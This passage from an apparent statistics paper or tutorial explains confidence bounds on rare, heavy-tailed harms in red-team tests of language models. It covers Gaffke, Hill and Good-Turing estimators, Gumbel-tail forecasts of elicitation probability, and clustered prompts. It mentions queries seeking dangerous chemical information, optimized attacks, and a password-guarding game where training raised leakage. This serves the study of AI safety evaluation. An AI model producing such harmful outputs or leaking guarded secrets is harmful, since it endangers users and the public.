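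The remaining method goes back to Gaffke's 2005 conjecture. It adds one imaginary score, equal to the cap M, to the sample and averages the n + 1 scores with random weights, drawn uniformly from all sets of non-negative weights that add to 1. The ceiling is the value that this random average exceeds 5% of the time. Learned-Miller and Thomas (2019) arrived at the same bound independently in *A New Confidence Interval for the Mean of a Bounded Random Variable*. They explained that each set of weights corresponds to a distribution that could have produced the sample, with any probability between two neighboring scores moved up to the higher one and any probability above the largest score moved to M. If every score is 0 or M, the ceiling is M times the Clopper-Pearson bound.

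Learned-Miller and Thomas proved that the ceiling is valid for distributions with two possible scores, one of them at the cap, but could not prove it for other distributions. Vlassis and Thomas (2026) proved Gaffke's conjecture for every sample size in *An Exact Distribution-Free Test for Means of Nonnegative Random Variables*, assuming only that the observations are independent and non-negative. The observations may have different distributions, but if the prompts come from fixed categories with different average severities, the theorem guarantees a ceiling only for the lowest of those averages. Drawing prompts at random from the whole population avoids this problem.

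The table gives 95% ceilings on the capped average for 1,000 prompts. With M = 10, the prompt that scored 40 counts as 10.

| Method | Sample A, M = 100 | Sample B, M = 10 | Sample B, M = 100 | Sample B, M = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McDiarmid | 3.87 | 0.40 | 3.91 | 38.7 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.86 | 0.13 | 1.01 | 8.77 |
| Betting, best constant stake | 0.299 | 0.061 | 0.353 | 3.04 |
| Gaffke | 0.299 | 0.051 | 0.353 | 3.04 |

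The ceiling depends more on the cap M than on the data. With M = 1,000, the Gaffke ceiling for Sample B is 3.04, and it would be 2.99 if there had been no failures. By the argument of the previous section, no valid method can go below 0.00299·M for a failure-free sample of this size. The empirical Bernstein ceiling is almost three times this minimum because of its last term.

The grading scale caps a judge's grades, and Gaffke's bound is usefully tighter than McDiarmid's here. If all 1,000 outputs get the lowest grade on a scale from 1 to 7, McDiarmid's upper bound on the average grade is 1.23 and Gaffke's is 1.02.

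### How good is Gaffke's interval?

*Exact, narrow and fast* (Abraham, 2026) compared nine confidence intervals for the mean of scores of 0, ½ or 1, and computed their coverage exactly by going through every possible outcome. With 30 observations, the two-sided 95% Gaffke interval had an average width of 0.268. The betting interval averaged 0.323, Hoeffding's (McDiarmid's inequality for an average) 0.470, and empirical Bernstein 0.847, which is most of the range. Student's t interval was slightly narrower than Gaffke's, at 0.251, but for some distributions it contained the true mean only 31% of the time. Abraham also provides Python and R packages that compute the Gaffke interval in less than a millisecond.

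Ming and colleagues prove that the Gaffke interval becomes as narrow as the normal interval as the sample grows, although its coverage is guaranteed at every sample size. The leading term of its width is also the smallest possible when the permitted error rate shrinks as the sample grows. Both results require a positive variance and a large sample. When failures are rare, a sample is large enough only if it contains many failures, so we can conclude little about Sample A from these results.

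For three or more observations, Ming and colleagues also construct a valid 95% interval that is never wider than Gaffke's interval and is sometimes narrower, though the gain is small in practice. *On the Order-Conditional Optimality of Gaffke's Bound* (Bissias and Learned-Miller, 2026) proves that no valid bound can improve on Gaffke's if it ranks all possible samples in the same order as Gaffke's does. The two results are compatible because the improved interval ranks some samples differently.

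### Adding an assumption about the harm above the cap

The harm above M equals the exceedance rate at M times the mean excess, which is the average amount by which failures worse than M exceed it. If the tester assumes that the mean excess is at most e, they can score each trial as min(Y, M), plus e if Y is above M. The expected value of this score is at least μ, and the score never exceeds M + e. A single Gaffke ceiling on its average is therefore a valid ceiling on μ, and the tester doesn't have to divide the 5% error rate between the two parts.

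For a Pareto tail, the mean excess is M/(α − 1), or 2M if α = 1.5. The next table uses this value for Sample A.

| Cap M | 95% ceiling on μ if α = 2.5 above M | 95% ceiling on μ if α = 1.5 above M |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0050 | 0.0090 |
| 10 | 0.050 | 0.090 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 | 5.0 | 9.0 |

A lower cap M gives a lower ceiling only because the tester assumes more. With M = 1,000, the assumption concerns only failures worse than 1,000, and the ceiling allows for a model whose failures all reach that level. With M = 1, the assumption covers the mean severity of all failures. The ceiling is then that mean times the Clopper-Pearson limit on the failure rate, so the sample contributes only its failure count.

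### Exceedance rates at several thresholds

A tester who doesn't want to assume a mean excess can report exceedance rates at several thresholds, each with its Clopper-Pearson upper bound. With four thresholds, dividing the 5% error rate equally, as with the policy areas and languages earlier, gives each bound 1.25%. This is enough for all four bounds to hold together with 95% confidence.

| Severity above | Prompts in Sample B | Separate 95% ceiling | Joint 95% ceiling |
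|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (any failure) | 3 | 0.77% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.47% | 0.64% |
| 100 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.44% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.30% | 0.44% |

The tester should choose the thresholds before seeing the scores. A ceiling at one threshold also applies at every higher one, because severities above 100 include all those above 1,000, so the four ceilings bound the whole exceedance curve with a descending staircase. With 100 thresholds, the ceiling for one that no prompt exceeded would rise only to 0.76%. The usual alternative is a band that covers every threshold at once by adding √(ln 20/(2n)) to each observed rate. With 1,000 prompts, that adds 3.9 percentage points, which is far too much for rare failures.

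The area under the staircase from 0 to M is an upper bound on the capped average. For M = 1,000 this bound is 4.6, compared with 3.04 from Gaffke's method, so Gaffke's method is better if only the average matters. But the staircase lets readers look up the bound at the threshold they care about, such as a legal definition of catastrophe. It also shows where the data run out, since the last two rows give the same bound, as would a threshold of a billion.

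### A known moment makes low estimates exponentially unlikely

A ceiling on μ is too low only if the sample mean falls well below μ, and for non-negative severities that lower tail is light even when the upper tail is heavy. Aminian (2026), in *Generalization Bounds Under Heavy-Tailed Losses*, studied losses that have a finite moment of some order q between 1 and 2, and may have infinite variance. As Eshima and colleagues state the result, for independent severities with the same distribution it becomes

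P(Ȳ ≤ μ − t) ≤ exp(−((q − 1)/q)·n·(t^q/E[Y^q])^(1/(q−1))), with 1 < q ≤ 2.

Setting the right-hand side to δ gives the ceiling

μ ≤ Ȳ + (E[Y^q])^(1/q)·((q/(q − 1))·ln(1/δ)/n)^((q−1)/q).

For q = 2, the probability is at most exp(−nt²/(2E[Y²])). The exponential Efron-Stein inequality gave the same formula with 4E[Y²] in place of 2E[Y²].

The proof is a version of Chernoff's method and depends on one inequality:

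e^(−u) ≤ 1 − u + u^q/q for every u ≥ 0.

Put u = λY and take expectations. Since 1 + x ≤ eˣ, this gives

log E[e^(λ(μ − Y))] ≤ λ^q·E[Y^q]/q.

Markov's inequality, with the best choice of λ, then gives the bound. Chernoff's method works for the lower tail, unlike the upper tail, because the exponent is −λY, so the exponential never exceeds 1 and gets closer to zero as severity grows.

Take 1,000 prompts, a failure rate of 0.001 and a tester who knows the moments.

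1. With α = 2.5 and q = 2, E[Y²] = 0.001 × 5 = 0.005. The 95% margin is √(2 × 0.005 × 3.00/1,000) = 0.0055.
2. With α = 1.5 the variance is infinite, so q must be below 1.5. For q = 1.25, E[Y^q] = 0.001 × 1.5/0.25 = 0.006. The margin is 0.006^0.8 × (5 × 3.00/1,000)^0.2 = 0.0072.

For α = 2.5, the one-sided Chebyshev-Cantelli margin is 0.0097. The new margin's advantage over Chebyshev-Cantelli grows with the confidence level. At 99.99% confidence, the new margin is 0.0096 and Chebyshev-Cantelli's is 0.22. For α = 1.5, the two-sided bound of Lei and colleagues had a half-width of 0.056. In this case the margin shrinks as n^(−0.2), so halving it takes 32 times as many prompts.

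### From averages to other statistics

Eshima and colleagues extend the bound to other functions f of independent observations. Their condition concerns redrawing one observation, as McDiarmid's does, but only in the direction that raises f. Let Dᵢ be the most by which redrawing Xᵢ could raise f. For each sample, average Dᵢ^q over Xᵢ with the other observations fixed, and add up the n results. If this sum never exceeds V, then

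P(f − E[f] ≥ t) ≤ exp(−((q − 1)/q)·(t^q/V)^(1/(q−1))).

To apply this to average severity, let f = −Ȳ. Replacing Yᵢ with zero raises f the most, so Dᵢ = Yᵢ/n. This has no upper limit, but its moment of order q is finite. Then V = E[Y^q]/n^(q−1), and the formula reduces to Aminian's bound.

The proof uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, D(P‖Q), which is the expected value under P of the log of the ratio of P's density to Q's. Let P be the distribution of the whole sample, and let Q be a tilted version that reweights each possible sample in proportion to e^(λf). Then

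log E[e^(λ(f − E[f]))] = D(P‖Q).

The entropy method described earlier bounds D(Q‖P) and then has to integrate over λ to recover the moment generating function. Eshima and colleagues bound the divergence in the other direction, D(P‖Q). They prove that it is at most a sum of n divergences, each for one observation with the others fixed, in the worst case over samples. This step, which they call reverse KL tensorization, removes the integration and gives a better constant when q is below 2. For an average, the observations remain independent after tilting and the divergences add up, so the new theorem matters only for nonlinear statistics.

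### The assumed moment already contains the failure rate

The margin of 0.0055 is less impressive than it looks. Because Y = B · S, its moments factor as

E[Y^q] = p·E[S^q].

A tester who enters E[Y²] = 0.005 has therefore assumed a failure rate of p = 0.001, which is one of the things the test is meant to find out.

Suppose instead that the tester knows only the severity distribution of failures, with α = 2.5, so that E[S] = 1.67 and E[S²] = 5. A failure rate is ruled out for Sample A if, at that rate, Aminian's heavy-tail bound on the probability of a clean sample is below 5%. This leaves failure rates up to 1.1% and an average severity of up to 0.018. Multiplying the Clopper-Pearson ceiling of 0.299% by the mean severity of a failure, 1.67, gives 0.0050, less than a third of that. With α = 1.5 and q = 1.25, the ceiling on average severity is 0.24 from Aminian's bound and 0.0090 from Clopper-Pearson.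 On a clean sample, counting failures therefore gives a much lower ceiling than Aminian's bound and requires less information about severity.

The same problem appears when the order q changes. With α = 1.5, the margin falls from 0.0072 at q = 1.25 to 0.0046 at q = 1.1, and it approaches μ = 0.003 as q approaches 1. The bound improves because the moment assumption gets closer to assuming the value of μ, the quantity being bounded.

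The tester might have a limit on E[Y²] from an outside source that doesn't depend on an assumed failure rate, such as a long record of losses per query. Even then, a cap works better on a clean sample. For any M, Y − M is at most Y²/(4M), so the harm above M is at most E[Y²]/(4M). The capped average is at most M times the failure rate. For Sample A with E[Y²] = 0.005, this gives

μ ≤ 0.00299·M + 0.00125/M,

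which is lowest at M = 0.65, where it equals 0.0039. Rodríguez-Gálvez, Rivasplata and colleagues (2024), in *A note on generalization bounds for losses with finite moments*, use truncation of this kind for learning rules. Their error bounds shrink as 1/√n when only the second moment is finite, and approach 1/n as higher moments become available. The bound of 0.0039 shows the same pattern, since it shrinks as 1/√n and a higher moment would make it shrink faster.

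Aminian's bound is better when failures are common. With thousands of failures, Ȳ is close to μ and the margin is small in comparison, while the bound from the cap and the count stays about a third too high for α = 2.5. Aminian's bound is therefore better suited to a harm that a large share of outputs cause to some degree, such as wasted money, than to one that appears three times in 1,000 prompts.

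### Robust estimators

When data have heavy tails, statisticians often replace the sample mean with an estimator that gives extreme observations less weight. Several such estimators need only a finite variance to have errors of the same size as the sample mean would have on normally distributed data.

The trimmed mean discards the k smallest and k largest observations. *Finite-sample properties of the trimmed mean* (Oliveira, Orenstein and Rico, 2025) proves that it is sub-Gaussian in this sense when the variance is finite, and the best possible up to constants when an adversary has corrupted part of the sample. In Sample B, trimming one observation from each end removes the 40 and lowers the estimate from 0.043 to 0.0032. Trimming three or more from each end lowers it to zero.

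The median-of-means estimator divides the sample into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. With 20 blocks of 50 prompts, the three failures in Sample B fall into at most three blocks. At least 17 block averages are zero, so the median is zero whatever the three failures scored. The estimate becomes positive only if about half the blocks contain a failure. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, a block needs about 693 prompts to have an even chance of containing one, so 20 blocks would need about 14,000 prompts.

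Catoni's estimator keeps every observation but lets its influence grow only logarithmically. It is the value θ that solves

Σᵢ ψ(a(Yᵢ − θ)) = 0, where ψ(x) = ln(1 + x + x²/2) for x ≥ 0 and ψ(−x) = −ψ(x).

The scale a depends on the assumed variance and, in the usual version, on the confidence level. With a variance of 0.005 and 95% confidence, a is about 1.09 and the estimate for Sample B is 0.0090. The prompt that scored 40 influences this estimate roughly as much as a score of 6 would influence an ordinary mean.

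An estimate of zero does not violate any guarantee, because each guarantee allows a margin of error. *Empirical risk minimization for heavy-tailed losses* (2014) gives a margin of 2√(2v·ln(1/δ)/n) for Catoni's estimator, where v is a known upper bound on the variance. The median-of-means margin from Eshima and colleagues requires at least 21 blocks at this confidence level. The table compares both estimators with the plain mean, assuming E[Y²] = 0.005.

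| Estimator | Estimate for Sample B | One-sided 95% margin | Ceiling for Sample B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample mean | 0.043 | 0.0055 | 0.049 |
| Catoni | 0.0090 | 0.011 | 0.020 |
| Median of means, 21 blocks | 0 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

All three estimates are zero for a clean sample, so the plain mean has the lowest upper bound. Robust estimators are designed to prevent large overestimates, and the plain mean is already protected against large underestimates when scores are non-negative. Eshima and colleagues also conclude from Aminian's result that one-sided guarantees do not always need a robust estimator.

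In Sample B the ranking reverses, and the robust ceilings are valid if the moment assumption is true. However, the sample gives good reason to doubt that assumption. If failures occurred at a rate of 0.001 with α = 2.5, only about one in 10,000 tests of 1,000 prompts would contain a severity of 40 or more. The mean squared score in Sample B is 1.6, more than 300 times the assumed 0.005. Catoni's estimator and the median of means rely on the assumption to discount the 40 as a fluke, but the 40 may be the first sign that the assumption is wrong.

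## Can the unseen tail be estimated from the failures already seen?

Instead of making a moment assumption, the tester could try to estimate the tail from the observed failures. Tail statistics, such as the largest severity, are not averages, so leave-one-out arguments give more here than σ²/n, the variance of a sample mean.

### The largest severity

Sort the scores from highest to lowest, Y₍₁₎ ≥ Y₍₂₎ ≥ … ≥ Y₍ₙ₎. Statisticians call these the order statistics. Deleting any prompt except the worst leaves the maximum unchanged, and deleting the worst lowers it to Y₍₂₎. The removal form of the variance proxy therefore has a single term:

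V = (Y₍₁₎ − Y₍₂₎)².

In Sample B it equals (40 − 2)² = 1,444. Boucheron and Thomas (2012), in *Concentration inequalities for order statistics*, extend the argument to the k-th largest score, for k up to n/2:

Var(Y₍ₖ₎) ≤ k · E[(Y₍ₖ₎ − Y₍ₖ₊₁₎)²].

For a Pareto tail, the worst of n prompts exceeds a high severity s with probability about n·p·s^(−α). The maximum and its gap to the second-largest score both have the same tail index as a single score, so E[V] is finite only if α is above 2. The second-largest score has a lighter tail, because the probability that two prompts both exceed s is proportional to s^(−2α), so its variance is finite whenever α is above 1.

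When E[V] is finite, it can be a very good bound on the variance of the maximum. Calculated from Boucheron and Thomas's large-sample limits, E[V] is 22% above the true variance for an exponential tail and 3% above it for α = 2.5. But the variance itself is large. At α = 2.5, the standard deviation of the maximum is about equal to its mean, and running more prompts does not reduce that ratio.

Boucheron and Thomas also prove an exponential version, which gives the right kind of bound for exponentially distributed scores, unlike the general exponential Efron-Stein inequality. Their version requires that the hazard rate, the density at s divided by the probability of exceeding s, never decreases. For a Pareto tail the hazard rate is α/s, which falls as s grows, so the theorem does not cover power laws.

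If prompts are independent draws from one population, the chance that prompt 1,001 is worse than all 1,000 before it is at most 1 in 1,001, averaged over samples, because each prompt is equally likely to be the worst. This bound requires no assumption about the tail, but how much worse the new failure would be depends on α. Under a Pareto tail with α = 1.5, a failure that exceeds the current maximum of 40 has an average severity of 120. With α = 1 or less, the average is infinite.

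### The Hill estimator

The logarithm of a Pareto variable has an exponential distribution with mean γ = 1/α. The Hill estimator, which researchers applied to the cyber and wildfire losses described earlier, uses this fact. It takes the score just below the k largest, Y₍ₖ₊₁₎, as a threshold and averages how far the k largest lie above it on a logarithmic scale:

γ̂ = (1/k) · Σᵢ ln(Y₍ᵢ₎/Y₍ₖ₊₁₎), with i running from 1 to k.

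The estimated tail index is 1/γ̂. Taking logarithms greatly reduces the influence of one extreme failure. If the score of 40 had been 4,000, one term of the sum would have grown by 4.6.

Sample B has three failures, so k can be at most 2, with 1.2 as the threshold. The two log-ratios are ln(40/1.2) = 3.51 and ln(2/1.2) = 0.51. Their average is γ̂ = 2.01, which gives α = 0.50. For an exact Pareto tail, kγ̂/γ follows a gamma distribution, which gives a 95% interval for α from 0.06 to 1.39. Average severity is infinite when α is 1 or less, which covers most of that interval.

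More failures narrow the confidence interval for the tail index α. Suppose severities follow an exact Pareto distribution that starts at 1, and the estimate of α happens to equal its true value of 1.5. The mean severity of a failure is α/(α − 1), which is 3 here, so a lower bound on α gives an upper bound on the mean.

| Failures found | Prompts needed at a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 | 95% lower bound on α | Ceiling on mean severity |
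|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10,000 | 0.81 | infinite |
| 30 | 30,000 | 1.08 | 13.5 |
| 100 | 100,000 | 1.26 | 4.8 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1.42 | 3.4 |

These ceilings do not contradict Bahadur and Savage's theorem, because they assume that the tail is exactly Pareto at every severity. Real distributions at best approach a power law. Boucheron and Thomas (2015), in *Tail index estimation, concentration and adaptivity*, describe the departure with a function η. The severity that one failure in t exceeds is

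U(t) = c · t^γ · exp(∫₁ᵗ η(s)/s ds),

where η(s) approaches zero as s grows, and is zero throughout for an exact Pareto distribution. If one failure in t exceeds the threshold, the bias of the Hill estimator is

b(t) = t · ∫ₜ^∞ η(v)/v² dv,

a weighted average of η over the whole tail beyond the threshold, including the part with no data. A larger k reduces the variance, which is close to γ²/k, but it brings in more ordinary failures and usually more bias. For any way of increasing k with the sample size, some power-law-like distribution makes the bias vanish as slowly as we like.

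The best compromise varies widely with the distribution. Boucheron and Thomas simulated samples of 10,000 from 12 distributions and found the k with the smallest error for each. This best k ranged from 15, where the typical relative error was 53%, to 3,172, where it was 2%. Finding it required knowing the true distribution, but they also propose a rule that needs only the data. The rule raises k as long as the new estimate agrees with the earlier ones, within sampling error. Its error was 1.4 to 3.6 times the error at the best k.

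To analyze this rule, they prove that the Hill estimator has sub-gamma tails. The proof treats it as a smooth function of independent exponential variables and limits its partial derivatives, which take the place of leave-one-out differences. The related variance bound is

Var(Z) ≤ 4·E[‖∇g‖²],

where ∇g is the vector of partial derivatives. For an exact Pareto tail it gives 4γ²/k, four times the true variance. The exponential bound applies only if k is at least 32 and at least 2·ln n, where n is now the number of failures. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that means more than 32,000 prompts. It also covers only the estimator's fluctuation around its own expected value. To control the bias, Boucheron and Thomas assume that |η(t)| is at most C·t^ρ for some constant C and some negative ρ. A tester would need values for both to compute an interval.

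Their simulations include distributions whose tail index changes abruptly at some severity. If a model's failures followed such a distribution and the change lay above the worst failure in the sample, the Hill estimate would describe only the milder failures. For example, we can't estimate the tail of harm from weapon designs using a sample of rude answers.

### Kinds of failure not yet seen

A tester can at least ask how likely the next prompt is to produce a new kind of failure. Assign every output to a kind, such as "no failure," "insult" or "working exploit," using a list of rules fixed before the test. The missing mass M is the total probability of all the kinds that are absent from the sample. I. J. Good and Alan Turing proposed estimating it by

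G = K₁/n,

where K₁ is the number of kinds that appeared exactly once.

The estimate can be explained by leaving out one prompt at a time and checking whether its kind appears among the other n − 1. The kind is missing exactly when the deleted prompt was its only example, so G is the share of prompts whose kind does not appear among the others. Its expected value is therefore the expected missing mass of a sample of n − 1 prompts, which exceeds the expected missing mass for n prompts by less than 1/n (Ben-Hamou, Boucheron and Ohannessian, 2017, *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts*). K₁ is also the removal-form variance proxy for the number of distinct kinds, the self-bounding count described earlier.

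The missing mass lies between 0 and 1, and it concentrates for every distribution of kinds. Ben-Hamou and colleagues report a sub-Gaussian variance factor of at most 1/(2n), so

P(M ≥ E[M] + t) ≤ e^(−nt²).

For 1,000 prompts, the 95% margin is 5.5 percentage points. A sharper upper-tail bound has a variance factor of 2·E[K₂₊]/n² and a scale of 1/n, where K₂₊ is the number of kinds seen at least twice and the expectation is for a sample whose size is Poisson with mean n. If E[K₂₊] is 10, the margin for 1,000 prompts falls to 1.4 points.

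Consider a weak model that fails on 200 of 1,000 prompts. The failures fall into 12 kinds, of which three appeared once and two appeared twice. Counting "no failure," the sample contains K = 13 kinds, and the Good-Turing estimate is 3/1,000, or 0.3%. Ben-Hamou and colleagues give a confidence bound for tests in which the number of prompts is Poisson with mean n:

M ≤ G + (√(6K·ln(1/δ)) + 5·ln(1/δ))/n.

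This upper bound and a matching lower bound hold together with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For 95% confidence, δ = 0.0125 and the ceiling is (3 + 18.5 + 21.9)/1,000, or 4.3%. The Clopper-Pearson ceiling on the model's whole failure rate is about 22%, so most future failures will probably be of familiar kinds. Ben-Hamou and colleagues also give a formula for the number of new kinds in a second test of the same size. It predicts about two here, and is accurate in large samples if the probabilities of the kinds roughly follow a power law.

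The method is less useful for a model that rarely fails. In Sample A every kind of failure is unseen, so the missing mass equals the failure rate. Good-Turing estimates it as zero, and the bound above gives 2.7%, nine times the Clopper-Pearson upper limit of 0.299%. The estimate also depends on how finely failures are divided into kinds, because a finer list puts more failures in kinds of their own. If every failure counts as a new kind, G is the observed failure rate.

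Keeping G/M close to 1 is harder than bounding M. When the probabilities of the kinds of failure fall off geometrically, G can be zero while M is not, even in large samples. No estimator achieves a small relative error for every distribution. A heavy tail helps because, when there are many rare kinds, many of them appear once and G/M approaches 1.

### Why the harm from unseen kinds has no such bound

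The leave-one-out argument also gives an estimate of the harm from unseen kinds of failure. The estimate is the sum of the severities of the failures whose kind appeared once, divided by n. Its expected value is the expected harm per prompt from kinds missing from a sample of n − 1 prompts. Suppose the two milder failures in Sample B were insults and the failure with severity 40 was a working exploit. Only the exploit's kind appeared once, so the missing mass estimate is 0.001 and the estimate of unseen harm is 0.04.

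Deleting or redrawing one prompt changes K₁ by at most 2, whatever the severities are. The same change can shift the estimate of unseen harm by any amount, so this estimate has the same weakness as average severity. If the sample had not included the exploit, the estimate would have been zero, however severe exploits are. An upper bound of 4.3% on the missing mass gives an upper bound on unseen harm only if the tester also has a limit on severity. If severity is known to be at most 1,000, the harm from unseen kinds of failure is at most 43 per prompt.

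### Forecasts from near misses

Good-Turing treats all refusals alike, although some prompts come much closer to producing a failure than others. Jones and colleagues measure this with the elicitation probability, the chance that a given query produces the target behavior when the tester samples the model's answer at random. A query with a probability of 1 in 10,000 will almost always draw a refusal in a single trial, but it is far more dangerous than one with a probability of 1 in 10 billion. Their method extrapolates the highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation to the highest among many more queries in deployment:

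1. Convert each elicitation probability q to a score ψ = −log(−log q), which rises with q.
2. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share S(ψ) of all queries that score higher.
3. Fit a straight line, log S(ψ) = aψ + b, by least squares. The slope a is negative.
4. Solve the line for the score that one query in n exceeds, −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

This is called the Gumbel-tail method, after the distribution that the largest score approaches when the tail is a straight line on this scale. If the line passes through the first two rows of the table below, each tenfold increase in the number of queries adds 0.3 to the score.

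| Share of queries that score higher | Score ψ | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.5 | 0.0005% |
| 1 in 1,000 | −2.2 | 0.012% |
| 1 in 100,000 | −1.6 | 0.7% |
| 1 in 10 million | −1.0 | 6.6% |

If log S(ψ) is linear in ψ with slope a, then e^ψ has a power-law tail with index −a. The forecast is therefore a tail-index estimate with k = 10, well below the 32 that the concentration bound for the Hill estimator requires. At that k, the Hill estimator has a relative standard error of about 32% even for an exact power law. An error of that size in the slope would lower the forecast for 100,000 queries from 0.7% to 0.25% or raise it to 1.7%.

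Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without refusal training wrote 100,000 queries for each. For most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which they could compute exactly with a single pass through the model. They split the queries into evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 and separate deployment sets of 10,000 to 90,000. They then forecast the highest elicitation probability in each deployment set for four Claude models. The baseline fitted a normal distribution to all the scores, which treats −log q as log-normal.

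| Forecast of the worst query | Gumbel-tail | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts below the true value | 34% | 72% |

An error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of the Gumbel-tail forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. With 10,000 deployment queries, increasing the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from 2.15 to 1.29 powers of ten.

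In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword, such as a required ingredient. The average error was only 0.17 powers of ten. They also forecast how often queries would exceed a fixed elicitation probability that no evaluation query had reached. The average error for those forecasts was about 0.8, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal method.

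### What replaces the coverage guarantee

These forecasts fell below the true value in 34% of samples, whereas a 95% upper confidence bound may do so in at most 5%. They are point forecasts, and Jones and colleagues leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The method has no coverage guarantee and relies instead on assumptions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) states them explicitly. The tail of the scores must stay close to a straight line out to the deployment size, and the evaluation set must contain the kinds of input that produce the highest scores in deployment.

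Extreme value theory offers some support for the straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many observations, suitably rescaled, tends toward one of three families of distributions, including the Gumbel. Jones and colleagues justify choosing the Gumbel by analogy with scaling laws for training language models. But the theory describes a limit and does not establish that ten scores from an evaluation of 1,000 are close to it. Schwarzer and Niekum point out that normal, lognormal, Pareto and bounded scores all depart from a straight line.

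They split the forecast error into parts. Random variation in the top scores tends to make the forecast too high when the line is fitted to ten points, which is consistent with the finding that fewer than half of the original forecasts were too low. Curvature can push the forecast either way, and a tail heavier than exponential makes it too low. The forecast is also too low when the evaluation set is missing a rare, dangerous kind of input, which is the missing-mass problem again. In one of their experiments, optimized attacks made up 0.32% of the prompts. An evaluation set of 44 had an 87% chance of containing none, while a deployment set of 891 had a 94% chance of containing at least one.

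### Later tests

Schwarzer and Niekum applied the forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic in the WildChat dataset, scoring each by the probability that the model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In an example they chose to show a large error, a line fitted to 250 evaluation prompts underestimated the highest probability in a deployment set of 2,050 other prompts by a factor of about 60, although that set was only about eight times as large. Jones and colleagues generated all the queries for a substance from a single instruction, so their evaluation sets may have been less likely to miss a rare kind of input.

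Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. This cut the squared forecast error by factors of 14 to 60 in two artificial settings, and a gentler version of the training cut it by a factor of 3.2 on the toxic prompts. The training needs a safeguard because it can also reduce the error by making the model predictably bad. In a password-guarding game, training without a safeguard and with a fixed split between evaluation and deployment prompts reduced the squared error from 2.9 to 0.33, but raised the highest probability of leaking the password from about 0.11 to over 0.5.

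Angell and colleagues report more favorable results. They estimated the probability of a harmful answer to each query by importance sampling, which draws answers from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights them. By applying extreme value theory to these estimates, they accurately predicted average and worst-case harm on unseen queries. They consider their estimates an improvement on the hand-crafted proxies Jones and colleagues used, such as the probability of one sentence. Better measurements of each query reduce one source of error, but they don't make up for kinds of query missing from the evaluation set.

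Other researchers avoid extrapolation by estimating the tail probability directly. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) calls the two approaches complementary, because direct estimates of elicitation probabilities could be used as inputs to the forecast. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) reach rare behavior in stages. They keep the prompts with the most severe outputs, generate similar ones, and repeat with a higher threshold. They estimate the probability of the final event by multiplying the shares that pass each threshold, so three stages with a 10% pass rate give 1 in 1,000. With as few as 200 evaluations, they estimated how often models produce extremely long outputs. The prompts came from an artificial distribution built from another model's vocabulary, and they caution that the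 probabilities do not estimate how common the behavior is in deployment.

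## Are red-team prompts independent draws from the population that matters?

Every bound so far assumes that prompts are independent draws from one population. Real prompt sets often violate this assumption, and they tend to differ from the prompts a model receives in use.

### Templates and paraphrases

Testers often write a small number of templates, such as a role-play scene with a gap for the forbidden request, and fill each one in many ways. A model that refuses one version of a template will probably refuse the others, so outcomes from the same template are correlated.

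Survey statisticians measure the resulting loss of information with the design effect. This is the true variance of an estimate divided by the variance it would have if all observations were independent. For clusters of m prompts it is approximately

1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where the intra-class correlation ρ is the share of the total variance that lies between clusters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* credits the formula to Kish (1965) and notes that confidence intervals widen by the square root of the design effect. Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size.

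Suppose 1,000 prompts come from 40 templates, with 25 prompts each. If all the prompts from a template have the same outcome, then ρ = 1, the design effect is 25, and the test contains only 40 independent observations. If no failures occur, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/40), or 7.2%, compared with 0.3% for 1,000 independent prompts.

For weaker correlations, Kaur warns against putting the effective sample size into the Clopper-Pearson formula, which requires a whole number of independent trials. Kaur instead recommends a beta-binomial model, in which each template has its own failure rate, drawn from a beta distribution. The table gives both ceilings for a clean test of 40 templates.

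| Correlation ρ | Design effect | Effective sample size | Ceiling from effective sample size | Beta-binomial ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.30% |
| 0.1 | 3.4 | 294 | 1.0% | 0.61% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 25 | 40 | 7.2% | 7.2% |

The tester cannot estimate ρ from a sample with no failures, because the outcomes do not vary between or within templates. A safer method is to count each template as one trial that fails if any of its prompts fails. The failure rate per prompt cannot exceed the failure rate per template, so 7.2% is a valid upper bound however strongly prompts within a template are correlated. The templates must still be independent draws from a population of templates, which is doubtful if one person wrote all 40.

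Writing more variants of the same templates cannot raise the effective sample size above the number of templates divided by ρ, the correlation between outcomes for prompts from the same template. With 40 templates and ρ = 0.1, that limit is 400, even for a million prompts.

### Leaving out a whole cluster

The Efron-Stein inequality requires independent observations, but one observation can be a whole list of outcomes. The tester can treat the 25 outcomes from a template as a single observation and remove or redraw them together. These leave-one-cluster-out differences give a valid variance bound if the templates are independent. Differences from single prompts don't give a valid bound when outcomes within a template are dependent. For example, if all 25 outcomes from a template are the same, the prompt-level calculation gives a variance of p(1 − p)/1,000, while the true variance is p(1 −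 p)/40. The extension by Baslingker and Virág, which lets a replacement depend on the original it replaces, doesn't help because it still requires the pairs to be independent of each other.

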